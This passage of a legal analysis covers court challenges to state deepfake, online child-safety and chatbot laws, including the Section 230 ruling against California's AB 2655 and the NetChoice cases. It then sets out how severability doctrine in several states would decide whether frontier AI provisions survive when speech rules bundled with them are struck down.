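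Mendez reasoned that removing content is a typical decision for a publisher, and that labelling a post resembles editing it because the label changes how the post appears. He struck down both duties, along with the duty to take reports, which existed only to serve them. He also struck down the reporting duty because another part of Section 230 protects services from liability for giving users the technical means to restrict objectionable material.

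He then considered severability and held that the "entire statute is preempted." He reasoned that the act as a whole imposed the state's own content moderation system on platforms, whereas Congress had wanted platforms to moderate themselves without the threat of lawsuits.

Mendez's injunction covered X Corp. and Rumble. Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert are not platforms, so their free-speech claims were still open. They settled the matter with California for the time being. The state promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 protects, and in return they agreed that Mendez need not decide whether the act violated the First Amendment.

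AB 2655 therefore counts as a speech rule defeated in court, but not as a First Amendment defeat. For a bundled statute, the relevant count includes speech rules struck down on any ground, because a frontier provision faces the same severability question whichever law invalidates the speech rule enacted with it. But the Section 230 argument itself does not carry over to frontier provisions, because a developer that has to report a critical incident with its own model is not being held responsible for someone else's post.

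### The state's appeal

California stopped defending AB 2839 but appealed the ruling on AB 2655 to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 (No. 25-6138). It filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026, and the challengers responded on March 11. MediaPost covered the dispute in *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

In its main arguments, as its opponents quote them, California says that a publisher is someone who makes choices, and that AB 2655 does not treat a platform as a publisher because it gives the platform no choice about a prohibited deepfake. X Corp. replied that taking this decision away from the platform is exactly what Section 230 forbids. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), which supported the challengers, called the state's argument "chutzpah."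 X Corp.'s reply seems right, because if the state's argument worked, a state could escape Section 230 by making its commands stricter.

California also argued that the act did not make platforms monitor their users, since they had to act only when someone reported a post. The challengers replied that Section 230 protects removal as well as monitoring. They also pointed out that once a platform had removed a deepfake, the act required it to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify and remove identical or substantially similar copies.

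A third argument is that platforms would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for their publishing decisions. X Corp. pointed out that this is true of every statute and that the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to statutory claims before.

California makes a stronger argument when it warns that Mendez's reading would stop states from regulating any harmful material that users post, including images of child sexual abuse. Among its opponents, Alliance Defending Freedom said the fear was exaggerated, because the Ninth Circuit has let some claims involving such images go ahead. FIRE and TechFreedom said that Section 230 does stop states from applying their own laws on these images to platforms that merely host them, and that Congress meant it to. The judges may want to know which answer is correct before they affirm.

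Mendez's extra reason for striking down the reporting duty also looks open to challenge. The text of that part of Section 230 protects a service from liability for action it has taken to help users restrict material, whereas AB 2655 would have made platforms liable for failing to act. If the Ninth Circuit rejected this reason, it could still strike down the reporting duty because the duty serves the removal and labelling rules. But the state would have a better chance of arguing that a complaints channel can survive without those rules.

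Even a complete win on appeal might not help California for long. If the Ninth Circuit vacates the Section 230 judgment, the agreement with Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert ends and their free-speech claims revive. Alliance Defending Freedom has already asked the court to affirm on First Amendment grounds if it prefers them to Section 230. It says California conceded in the district court that AB 2655 is content-based and subject to strict scrutiny. AB 2655 would probably face the same objections as AB 2839, because it uses nearly the same definition of deceptive content and the same test of likely harm to a candidate.

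The platforms also have practical objections. The 2026 elections had at least 866 candidates under the act's definition, and "elected officials" could include hundreds of thousands of people across the country. Rumble, whose users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, relies on human reviewers. For each report, a reviewer would have had a day and a half to find out, for example, whether a candidate for the state assembly had really said what the video showed. Deleting the video would have been the safest choice, because the act penalized platforms only for leaving too much up.

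### What the separate acts show

Newsom signed a third act, AB 2355, on the same day. It requires political committees to disclose when they have used AI to generate or substantially alter an advertisement. Kohls's suit challenged only the other two acts, and AB 2355 remained law.

Because AB 2355 was enacted separately, Mendez's refusal to sever any part of AB 2839 could not affect it. That does not establish that separate enactment saved AB 2355.

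But AB 2355 might well have survived inside a larger act too. It applies to political committees, and the plaintiffs, who were satirists, a lawyer and two platforms, had no obvious reason to challenge it and might have lacked standing to do so. Its survival does not show that it is constitutional, because Mendez never considered it. It compels disclosure from a narrower group of speakers, and courts have long been more tolerant of such rules in campaign advertising, but a committee that objected could still sue.

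The two California acts that were struck down, AB 2839 and AB 2655, are a better test of whether passing provisions as separate acts helps. Kohls challenged both in a single complaint on the day they were signed, so separation didn't prevent a lawsuit over either. But it meant that the challengers needed a legal ground against each act, that Judge Mendez ruled on them separately, and that California could appeal one ruling without appealing the other. A frontier AI provision in its own act would have the same advantages.

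### Suits in other states

Kohls's lawyers sued Minnesota ten days after they sued California, on behalf of Kohls and Mary Franson, a state representative. They challenged a law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes to influence an election. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino refused a preliminary injunction without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment. She held that Kohls lacked standing because his labelled parodies were not realistic enough to count as deepfakes under the law's definition. Franson had standing but had waited 16 months after the law passed, and the delay counted against her, as delay later did against xAI in the nudification case.

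The same satirist won in California and lost in Minnesota, partly because the two judges disagreed about whether a law on deceptive fakes covered his videos. A definition that clearly excludes parody can leave a state's most sympathetic opponents without a case. Others can still challenge the law, as X Corp. has since done in Minnesota.

The Babylon Bee also challenged Hawaii's law, and a federal judge issued an injunction on January 30, 2026, in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez*. Alliance Defending Freedom describes the law as similar to California's and cites the decision in arguing that AB 2655 fails strict scrutiny. It does not specify in its brief how much of the Hawaii law the judge blocked. Judges have now blocked rules on AI in election speech in three states, including Montana, which lost in September 2026.

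These results suggest that a court is likely to strike down a broad ban on political deepfakes. They are less informative about narrower rules, such as a ban on fakes that give voters the wrong polling date, which Mendez suggested might be acceptable.

| Law | Ground of decision | How much of the act the court blocked |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (deceptive election content) | First Amendment, the state constitution's free-speech clause, and vagueness | All of it, for the named plaintiffs; the state did not appeal |
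| California AB 2655 (duties on large platforms) | Section 230, with no free-speech ruling | All of it, for X Corp. and Rumble; the state agreed not to enforce it against other protected services while the judgment stands |
| California AB 2355 (disclosure by political committees) | None, because Kohls's suit did not cover it | Nothing |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law | Lack of standing (Kohls) and delay (Franson), with no free-speech ruling | Nothing in the Kohls suit |
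| Hawaii's election deepfake law | First Amendment, as Alliance Defending Freedom describes it | Blocked on January 30, 2026; the brief gives no details of the scope |

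## How did online child-safety laws fare in court?

States lost most of the early cases over their laws on children's use of social media, but they have done much better on appeal since 2025. NetChoice has brought most of the suits, sometimes with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group. By August 2025, at least a dozen states had restricted minors' access to social media. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* reported that NetChoice was then pressing ten lawsuits and mostly winning.

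The social media part of Connecticut's act contains a parental consent rule, a daily time limit and a warning label. Other states have tried all three, and each type of provision has its own record in court.

### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Both sides now cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 27, 2025. The case concerned a Texas law that requires a website to check its visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. A trade group for the pornography industry argued for strict scrutiny because the law would make adults prove their age before seeing material they have a right to see.

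The Court upheld the law 6-3 under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that minors have no First Amendment right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep it from them, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

The decision gave states an argument for a more lenient test whenever a law involves age checks. Mississippi used it a month later, telling the Supreme Court in its *Response to Application* (2025) that its social media law should face intermediate scrutiny at most. But the comparison with pornography is limited, because teenagers have a right to see most of the speech they encounter on social media.

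The Ninth Circuit took a middle position in the Age-Appropriate Design Code case. Johnson (2026) recounts in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the judges repeated the Supreme Court's remark that adults have no right to avoid age verification, but noted that the Court had not addressed age estimation in general, especially where a user can see the content without it. Johnson, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting California, advises legislators to use age checks to trigger privacy protections and to be more careful about using them to block content.

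### Age checks and parental consent

Ohio's Parental Notification by Social Media Operators Act requires certain sites to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. It covers sites that children are likely to use and that let people build profiles, make connections and post. Fines can reach $10,000 a day. The act does not require sites to verify age, and the state's lawyer said a site would not be at fault if a child lied about their age.

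A federal judge blocked Ohio's act just before it was due to take effect in January 2024, then blocked it permanently in April 2025. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* on June 18, 2026, but the three judges disagreed on almost every issue.

Judge Eric Clay thought the act was content-based. To decide whether children are likely to use a site, officials may look at its subject matter or at whether it features celebrities who appeal to children. The act also exempts sites where users only comment on stories from established news outlets. He therefore applied strict scrutiny and held that the act satisfied it.

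He had to explain why Ohio should win when California had lost *Brown*, the 2011 case on violent video games. He argued that California had restricted particular content, whereas Ohio lets a child see anything on a site once a parent agrees. He also thought Ohio had better evidence of harm, and that involving parents would itself reduce the harm.

Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio without deciding whether the act was constitutional. She thought NetChoice had not shown enough about the act's full range of applications to bring a facial challenge under *Moody*. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented because he thought the act failed strict scrutiny. Ohio won 2-1, but only one judge held that a state may require parental consent for social media.

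The evidence of harm is also less conclusive than Clay's opinion implies. The Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which he relied on, cites a study of 6,595 adolescents in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. But most of the research is correlational, according to the advisory. Batchelder described a better-designed study, which used Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges as a natural experiment and found that depression rose 9% over its baseline and anxiety 12%. Its subjects were college-aged, though, and Ohio's act protects children under 16. Mike Masnick of Techdirt criticizes Clay for saying little about the benefits of social media, which the advisory also describes, especially for gay and transgender teenagers whose parents disapprove of them.

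Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not rely on the rights of its members' young users. Clay thought the platforms' interests conflicted with those of their young users, citing an estimate that six platforms earned $11 billion a year from advertising to American minors. NetChoice replied in its *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026) that the Supreme Court had considered minors' rights in *Brown*, even though the only plaintiffs were trade associations. If other courts adopt the Sixth Circuit's view, trade groups will have to rely on the platforms' own speech, an argument that is harder to make against a rule on who may open an account.

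Ohio still cannot enforce the act. On August 17, the Sixth Circuit's *Order* (2026) put the ruling on hold so that NetChoice could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

Mississippi's law, which requires age verification and parental consent, is in force, although trial judges have blocked it twice. The Fifth Circuit (2025), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the first injunction in April 2025 because the trial judge had not done the factual analysis that *Moody* requires. NetChoice then made a narrower request, and in June the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi blocked the challenged parts of the law as applied to certain NetChoice members. The Fifth Circuit suspended that order a month later, and on August 14 the Supreme Court left that suspension in place.

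Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the only justice to explain his vote, agreed with the refusal to block Mississippi's law but wrote that the law probably violates the First Amendment. He voted against NetChoice because it had not shown that the harm to its members outweighed the harm to the state (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children's access to social media*). Mississippi can therefore enforce the law.

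Florida did better on the constitutional question. Its law, HB 3, bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. Judge Mark Walker blocked it in June 2025. In November, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, voted 2-1 to let the state enforce it during the appeal, finding that the law "likely" satisfies the First Amendment (Calvert 2026, *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*).

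The majority applied intermediate scrutiny. Florida's law identifies platforms partly by features such as endless scrolling, which the judges did not consider a restriction on content. MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions* quotes them as saying the law "simply prevents them from creating accounts on platforms that employ addictive features." Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, arguing that a child without an account often cannot speak online at all. Both sides have a point, since a child can watch many videos without an account but cannot post one.

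Trial judges in other states have continued to side with NetChoice, blocking consent or age-check laws in Utah, Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana and Nebraska. The appeals were all pending in August 2026. The Louisiana injunction, issued in December 2025, is permanent and covers Meta, YouTube, X and other large platforms. Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025) reported that Judge John deGravelles wrote "the Court breaks no new ground here" and held that the law burdened too much speech even if social media does harm minors. He also struck down the state's limits on advertising to minors and messaging them, according to NetChoice.

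In June 2026, Judge John Gerrard applied strict scrutiny and blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules (Calvert, 2026, *Another Parental-Consent Statute, Another Injunction*). But he let the state enforce a rule requiring platforms to give parents tools to monitor their children's messages. NetChoice appealed that part of the ruling (MediaPost, 2026, *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law*).

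A Texas law moves the age check from the platform to the app store, where minors need a parent's permission to download most apps. A judge blocked the law in December 2025, but an appeals court let it take effect. On July 6, 2026, the Supreme Court left it in force while the lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*).

### Limits on feeds and design

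Some states let children open accounts but regulate what platforms do with those accounts. Unless a parent consents, California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds," which an algorithm selects using data about the user. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block the feed rules. Whether a feed counts as the platform's own expression depends on how the feed works, and NetChoice had not shown enough about that to justify blocking the rules in general.

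The court did block a smaller rule that required platforms to hide "like" counts from minors by default. It applied strict scrutiny to that rule and held that California had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health.

NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules as applied to its members because each platform's feed is different, so three large platforms sued separately in November 2025 over how the law applies to them. The platforms call the law a content-based restriction, while California says it is protecting children from features built to keep them scrolling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. Losing a facial challenge can lead to more lawsuits, although each puts less of the law at risk.

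Virginia's SB 854 would have capped minors' social media use at one hour a day. A federal judge blocked it on February 27, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). In a passage that NetChoice quotes, the judge wrote that the state has no authority to block minors' access to constitutionally protected speech. A time limit applies to the whole platform, so a teenager who has used up the hour cannot read the news there either. Connecticut's limit is narrower because it covers only the personalized feed.

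Arkansas's Act 901 banned features that a platform knows have certain harmful effects on users. A judge blocked it in December 2025, finding that it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Another Arkansas law, Act 900, made platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behavior in minors. In April 2026, a judge blocked it for NetChoice's members, partly because it was probably too vague, according to Mealey's' *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors' Social Media Access Law* (2026). A platform can more easily check whether it sends notifications at midnight than predict which designs a jury will find addictive.

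Texas's 2023 law HB 18 also required platforms to monitor and filter what minors see. A trial judge blocked that duty in 2024. The Fifth Circuit is the appeals court most receptive to age checks, but it affirmed the block on this content rule, on different grounds, on July 24, 2026, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). Four days later, NetChoice cited the ruling in challenging a similar duty in Mississippi's law, according to MLex's *NetChoice says win against Texas law supports stay of Mississippi child-safety law* (2026).

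NetChoice filed two more suits in November 2026. The first challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts algorithmic feeds for minors (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The other challenged Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

Vermont's act requires platforms to use "proportionate" age checks and imposes a duty of care covering how their design and data use affect minors. NetChoice says the state has not explained what "proportionate" means, and that the act bars platforms from using information about minors that would help find and remove underage accounts (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). The act exempts businesses whose main purpose is journalism. Clay cited a similar exemption when he called Ohio's act content-based, so Vermont may have to defend its act under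 strict scrutiny. But Johnson says Vermont's legislators wrote more precise language than California's, which should help against the vagueness claim.

### Warning labels

Warning labels have fared worst of the three, though few courts have ruled on them. Colorado required social media companies to tell minors how their products affect health. In November 2025, Judge William Martínez issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the law probably violates the First Amendment (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). Colorado has appealed to the Tenth Circuit.

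Three more states have passed warning laws, and NetChoice has sued all of them:

- Minnesota requires a mental health warning when users log in. The state has asked the court to dismiss the case, and NetChoice replied in July that the law makes platforms "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*.
- California's AB 56 requires a similar warning. NetChoice sued in October 2026, as Bilyk (2026), in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*, reported.
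- New York's S4505 requires warnings about addictive features. NetChoice sued on November 13, 2026, according to Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, and it relies on the Colorado ruling.

A state would want a court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to these labels, but that test requires the message to be purely factual and uncontroversial. The unsettled science hurts states most under this requirement. Ohio could use the Surgeon General's advisory to show that it had good reason to act, and Clay accepted that some uncertainty remained. But a state that wants *Zauderer* has to show that its warning is hardly in dispute, and according to the same advisory, most of the research is correlational. A label reporting what the Surgeon General has said would be easier to defend than one asserting that social media causes depression, though a platform could still object to delivering the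 government's side of an argument.

Connecticut's warning does not start until January 2028, so the Tenth Circuit may well have ruled on Colorado's by then. That ruling would not bind a court in Connecticut, but the court would consider it.

### How the two sides read the trend

The Supreme Court does not appear to have agreed to hear any of the social media cases. NetChoice has told the Court that Ohio's parental consent law is unconstitutional, as MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* reported. The Court's orders on Mississippi's law and the Texas app store law decided only whether the states could enforce the laws while the lawsuits continued.

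Johnson, who supports the laws, calls the Ninth Circuit's two recent decisions "an important shift" and thinks legislators now know how to write a law that survives in court. In her view, they should define covered businesses by their users or design, without referring to content, and avoid vague phrases like "best interests of children." She also points out that juries have begun to hold platforms responsible for addictive design, which makes it easier to describe these laws as product regulation.

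NetChoice sees the state victories as exceptions or delays. In a statement, it describes the Ohio ruling as a break from "a clear national consensus" and says that most judges who have considered similar laws have blocked them. It also emphasizes Kavanaugh's opinion. Masnick agrees with NetChoice about the law but is more pessimistic about where the courts are heading. He thinks they are extending *Free Speech Coalition* beyond pornography, as Techdirt had warned they would.

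As NetChoice says, trial judges have continued to block these laws at a steady rate. Appeals courts have been much more favorable to the states since April 2025, but many of their rulings for the states did not find the law constitutional. The Fifth Circuit sent the first Mississippi case back for more analysis, Batchelder relied on the lack of a record, and the Ninth Circuit left the California platforms free to sue again. The Eleventh Circuit's order is the states' best evidence, but it is a prediction made early in the case.

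The legal risk to a speech rule in a bundled statute now depends heavily on where the suit is filed and what the rule does. In 2024, it was reasonable to expect a court to block almost any restriction on minors' social media accounts. A parental consent rule now has a fair chance of surviving a challenge in the Fifth, Sixth or Eleventh Circuit, while a warning label requirement still looks likely to be blocked.

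### Chatbot laws

Chatbot rules are the speech rules most likely to appear alongside frontier provisions, but no state companion-chatbot law appears to have faced a First Amendment suit as of early December 2026. The closest case is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, which concerns images and has produced no appellate ruling on free speech.

So far, the First Amendment has mostly come up as a defense when families sue chatbot companies. In the first of these cases, Character.AI, the chatbot service run by Character Technologies, argued that the First Amendment barred all of the family's claims, according to Bloomberg Government. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, so the early Florida ruling remains the main one on chatbot output. Kentucky has since sued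 Character.AI, which could give a court another chance to rule on chatbot output.

Free-speech advocates expect the social media cases to apply to chatbot laws as well. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, compares New York's chatbot proposals to the social media laws that other states have tried to enforce. New York already requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human and to direct users who mention self-harm to crisis services. Another bill would shut a chatbot down for 24 hours if a user appeared to be considering self-harm.

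The comparison works better for some chatbot rules than for others. A required reminder that the user is talking to software should have a much better chance under *Zauderer* than a social media warning, because nobody disputes that the reminder is true. Limits on sexual material for minors could be defended under *Free Speech Coalition*, at least where the material is obscene for minors. No similar precedent supports Connecticut's rule against a chatbot sounding lonely when a child wants to leave. A court that treats chatbot output as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny to that rule, because it depends on what the chatbot says.

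The Sixth Circuit's ruling on standing could also affect chatbot companies. The Florida judge let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, but Clay's objection to NetChoice would also apply to a chatbot company that profits from the long conversations the state considers harmful. He stressed that the Ohio case was unusual, but a state's lawyers would still cite it. If the company couldn't rely on its users' rights, it would have to show that the output is its own speech, which is harder when no employee wrote or read the words.

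### How much of each law the courts blocked

Trial courts have sometimes blocked an entire child-safety law and sometimes only certain provisions. The table lists the main examples of each, and its last column shows the status of cases still on appeal as of August 2026.

| Scope | Law | What the court blocked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole law | California's Age-Appropriate Design Code | Everything, twice | The Ninth Circuit undid most of both orders |
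| Whole law | Mississippi HB 1126, first order | Everything | The Fifth Circuit vacated the order in April 2025 |
| Whole law | Ohio's Parental Notification Act | Everything | The Sixth Circuit reversed in June 2026, but its ruling is on hold |
| Whole law | Virginia SB 854 | The daily time limit, which is the law's main rule | Appeal pending in the Fourth Circuit |
| Part | Mississippi HB 1126, second order | The challenged provisions, for certain NetChoice members | The Fifth Circuit suspended the order in July 2025; appeal pending |
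| Part | Florida HB 3 | The rules on minors' social media accounts | The Eleventh Circuit suspended the order in November 2025; appeal pending |
| Part | Texas HB 18 | The duty to monitor and filter content | The Fifth Circuit affirmed in July 2026 |
| Part | California SB 976 | Smaller provisions, including the one on "like" counts | The feed rules stand; three platforms are suing separately |
| Part | Louisiana's social media law | Age checks and limits on accounts, advertising and messages, for major platforms | Appeal pending in the Fifth Circuit |
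| Part | Nebraska's Parental Rights in Social Media Act | Age verification and parental consent | The monitoring tools rule stands; appeal pending in the Eighth Circuit |
| Part | Colorado's warning law | The required health warning | Appeal pending in the Tenth Circuit |

Appeals courts have reviewed injunctions against entire laws in California, Mississippi and Ohio, and none has survived intact. Narrower orders have done somewhat better, though the Florida and Mississippi entries show that they can fail too. In the Ohio appeal, NetChoice did not seriously dispute that an injunction should protect only its own members.

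A "whole law" in this table can also be a small part of what the legislature passed. The Ohio judge blocked the Parental Notification Act, one section of the state code that the legislature enacted in House Bill 33, the state's two-year budget. The injunction did not affect the rest of the budget, which was unrelated to social media.

Other challengers have been similarly selective. NetChoice's complaint against the Minnesota warning label challenges only one section in article 19 of a much larger act (NetChoice 2026, footnote). The trade groups that sued over Florida's HB 3 did not challenge its section requiring pornography sites to check ages.

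The Texas pornography law originally required both age checks and health warnings, but only the age checks survived in court. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit kept the warnings blocked but allowed the age checks, which the Supreme Court upheld a year later in *Free Speech Coalition*. Both rules applied to the same websites and aimed to protect the same children, so they are more closely related than a chatbot rule and a duty to protect whistleblowers at an AI developer.

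## When part of a statute falls, what decides whether the rest survives?

State law decides whether the rest of a state statute survives, even in federal court. A federal judge who blocked Connecticut's rules on AI companions would have to use Connecticut's severability law to decide whether the whistleblower section of the same act stays in force.

The US Supreme Court enforced this principle in *Leavitt v. Jane L.* (1996). A trial judge had struck down Utah's limits on abortions in the first 20 weeks of pregnancy. A federal appeals court then struck down the limits on later abortions too, reasoning that the legislature would not have wanted one without the other. The Supreme Court reversed, because the legislature had written into the law that it would have passed each provision even if others proved unconstitutional.

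States word their tests differently, but under most of them the rest of the act survives if it can work by itself and the legislature would have wanted it to.

### California's three requirements

California splits the first of those questions in two. A court there may cut out an invalid provision if it is "grammatically, functionally, and volitionally separable," as the Ninth Circuit put it, quoting the California Supreme Court's decisions in *Calfarm Insurance Co. v. Deukmejian* (1989) and *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011). In *Calfarm*, the state court removed two provisions from a voter initiative on insurance rates and kept the rest.

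An invalid provision is **grammatically separable** if a court can cross out its words and leave the others intact. Suppose an act bars developers from releasing a model that produces "deceptive or dangerous output." If the ban on deceptive output is unconstitutional, a judge can delete "deceptive or" and the sentence still makes sense. If the legislature had instead written "harmful output" to cover both kinds, the judge would have no separate words for deceptive output to delete.

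**Functional separability** means that the remaining rules can operate without the part struck down. Suppose one section requires chatbot companies to log their conversations with minors, and the next requires a yearly audit of those logs. If a court strikes down the first section, the text of the second still makes sense, but there are no logs to audit.

The remainder of a statute has **volitional separability** if the legislature would have passed it knowing that the invalid part would fall. Suppose an act bans companion chatbots for children and, in exchange, protects chatbot companies from lawsuits by adults. Without the ban, the legal protection is still grammatical and still works, but few of the legislators who voted for the exchange would have voted for the protection alone.

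The third requirement causes most of the difficulty, because it concerns a vote that never took place. *Matosantos* made it easier to meet. A court asks whether legislators, knowing that only part of the act would be valid, "would have preferred that part to nothing," rather than whether they would have preferred the whole act to the part, since they nearly always would have.

That case concerned two linked bills that California passed in 2011. One dissolved the state's roughly 400 redevelopment agencies, and the other let an agency survive if its city or county agreed to make payments to schools and other local services. The court struck down the second bill and kept the first, so the agencies could no longer avoid dissolution. The court had to consider severability across separate bills because the legislature had designed them to work together. Splitting a package into several acts therefore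 does not always avoid the question of severability.

Judges infer what the legislature wanted from the statute's statement of purpose and the record of how it passed. The order in which the legislature made amendments is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the Age-Appropriate Design Code case, the Ninth Circuit thought the trial judge had given that order too much weight, partly because the same amendments had changed several other things.

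The opinion also cites two speech cases in which courts refused to sever. In *Metromedia v. City of San Diego* (1982), the California Supreme Court would not narrow an unconstitutional billboard ban, because the result would have been less effective than the city intended. In *Acosta v. City of Costa Mesa* (2013), the Ninth Circuit would not save an ordinance against "insolent" behavior at council meetings by narrowing it, because it would no longer have covered the speech the city meant to prohibit.

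In each of the California cases where courts were least willing to sever, the remainder was a weaker version of the same speech rule. A frontier provision in a bundled statute is usually a different rule with a different purpose, so removing the speech rule does not weaken it. Those cases are therefore a poor guide to whether a whistleblower section would survive.

### What a severability clause does

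In California, a severability clause creates a presumption that the rest of a statute survives when part of it is struck down, but the absence of a clause does not create the opposite presumption. NetChoice argued that it should, and the Ninth Circuit replied that the California Supreme Court had repeatedly treated neither the presence nor the absence of a clause as conclusive.

Federal judges have long taken a similar view of severability clauses. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1924 that such a clause is "an aid merely; not an inexorable command." In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down the labor rules in a federal coal statute and discarded its price controls with them, despite a clause saying the price controls should survive. More recently, a severability clause did not save any part of California's deepfake law, AB 2839.

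Courts are cautious about severability clauses for two reasons. First, drafters copy them from one bill to the next, so the wording may be weak evidence of what legislators thought about this particular act. Second, a clause cannot supply a missing part that the remaining rules need to work. In the example above, without the logging requirement, the auditors would have nothing to review, even if the act declared the audits severable.

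A more specific clause is better evidence. One clause in the Connecticut General Statutes, in a part of the insurance code, declares that the legislature would have adopted the remaining provisions without any invalid ones. That answers the volitional question directly, much as the Utah clause did in *Leavitt*. A judge could still doubt the declaration, but would have to explain why the legislature was wrong about what it would have adopted.

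Legislatures can also include an inseverability clause, which provides that if one part of an act falls, the rest falls too. In *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a cap on certain malpractice damages, and then the entire act because it contained such a clause.

### Connecticut, New York, Illinois and Utah

Connecticut's SB 5 has no severability clause, but that matters much less than it might because the state has a general one. Under section 1-3 of the Connecticut General Statutes, if a court holds a provision of any act invalid, "such invalidity shall not affect other provisions or applications of such act." The section is at least as old as the state's 1949 code, so this default was already in place when legislators passed SB 5.

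Read literally, section 1-3 goes further than most such laws. The equivalent in Vermont, in Vermont Statutes Online's *Severability of provisions*, protects only those provisions "that can be given effect" without the invalid one, and Connecticut's text has no such limit. The state's courts have added one, however. According to the case notes printed under section 1-3, a challenger can overcome the presumption by showing that:

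- the invalid part and the rest are so connected and dependent on each other as to indicate that the legislature meant them to stand or fall together; and
- the legislature would not have adopted the rest independently.

The "and" matters for SB 5. A challenger's best evidence would be the political deal behind the act, which bears on the second point but does little to prove the first, because the whistleblower section does not depend on any of the speech rules.

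Connecticut could also try to keep the political history out of the case by arguing that the text of section 1-3 is plain. Under section 1-2z of the same statutes, courts may not consider outside evidence of a law's meaning when its text is plain and gives workable results. But a challenger would answer that severability depends on what the legislature would have done, which the text alone cannot show.

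Some Connecticut laws have their own severability clauses, even though section 1-3 makes them unnecessary. For example, the rules under which employers jointly insure themselves against workers' compensation claims have one that adds very little to section 1-3. A challenger would therefore have only a weak argument that the legislature knew how to write a clause and chose to leave it out of SB 5.

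Illinois also has a general rule, Section 1.31 of its Statute on Statutes, which makes the provisions of every later act severable if they can take effect without the invalid part, unless the act provides otherwise. A frontier bill such as the state's SB 315 would therefore be presumed severable even without its own severability clause. To overcome that presumption, a challenger has to show much the same kind of mutual dependence as in Connecticut.

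Illinois courts sometimes void an entire law because parts of it are unconstitutional. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the state's supreme court held several central parts of a law on injury lawsuits unconstitutional, including a cap on damages for pain and suffering, and then voided the rest. An act whose parts all serve one program risks the same result, but SB 5 is a collection of programs.

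New York's test comes from a 1920 opinion by Benjamin Cardozo, later a US Supreme Court justice. He asked whether the legislature, had it foreseen that part of the statute would be invalid, would have wanted the court to enforce the rest or reject the whole statute. He wrote that judges should answer this practically, by considering how the law would work "if the knife is laid to the branch instead of at the roots."

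New York's highest court struck down an entire county law against cyberbullying in *People v. Marquan M.* (2014). The county admitted that the law was too broad and asked the court to keep a narrower version that protected children from a few kinds of abuse. The judges agreed that a law of that sort could be constitutional, but they declined to save this one because they would have had to rewrite it.

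Utah courts look first for the legislature's stated intent. If they find none, they ask whether the remainder still works and serves the legislature's purpose. Either of the two safety plans in the state's failed HB 286 could probably have met this test on its own.

The choice of state would therefore make little difference to a self-contained frontier provision, but it could matter more where a single duty covers both catastrophic risks and speech.

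### The clauses compared

The table compares the wording that would apply to the main frontier laws and bills. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and a negotiated amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's severability clause is in the amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, but not in the ten sections of the codified article, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

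| Law or bill | Source of the rule | What the wording protects | Conditions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Section 5(a) of the act | Other provisions and other applications | Only those that "can be given effect" without the invalid part |
| New York RAISE Act | Section 4 of the amending act | The remainder of the act | Confines a judgment to the part "directly involved in the controversy"; does not mention invalid applications |
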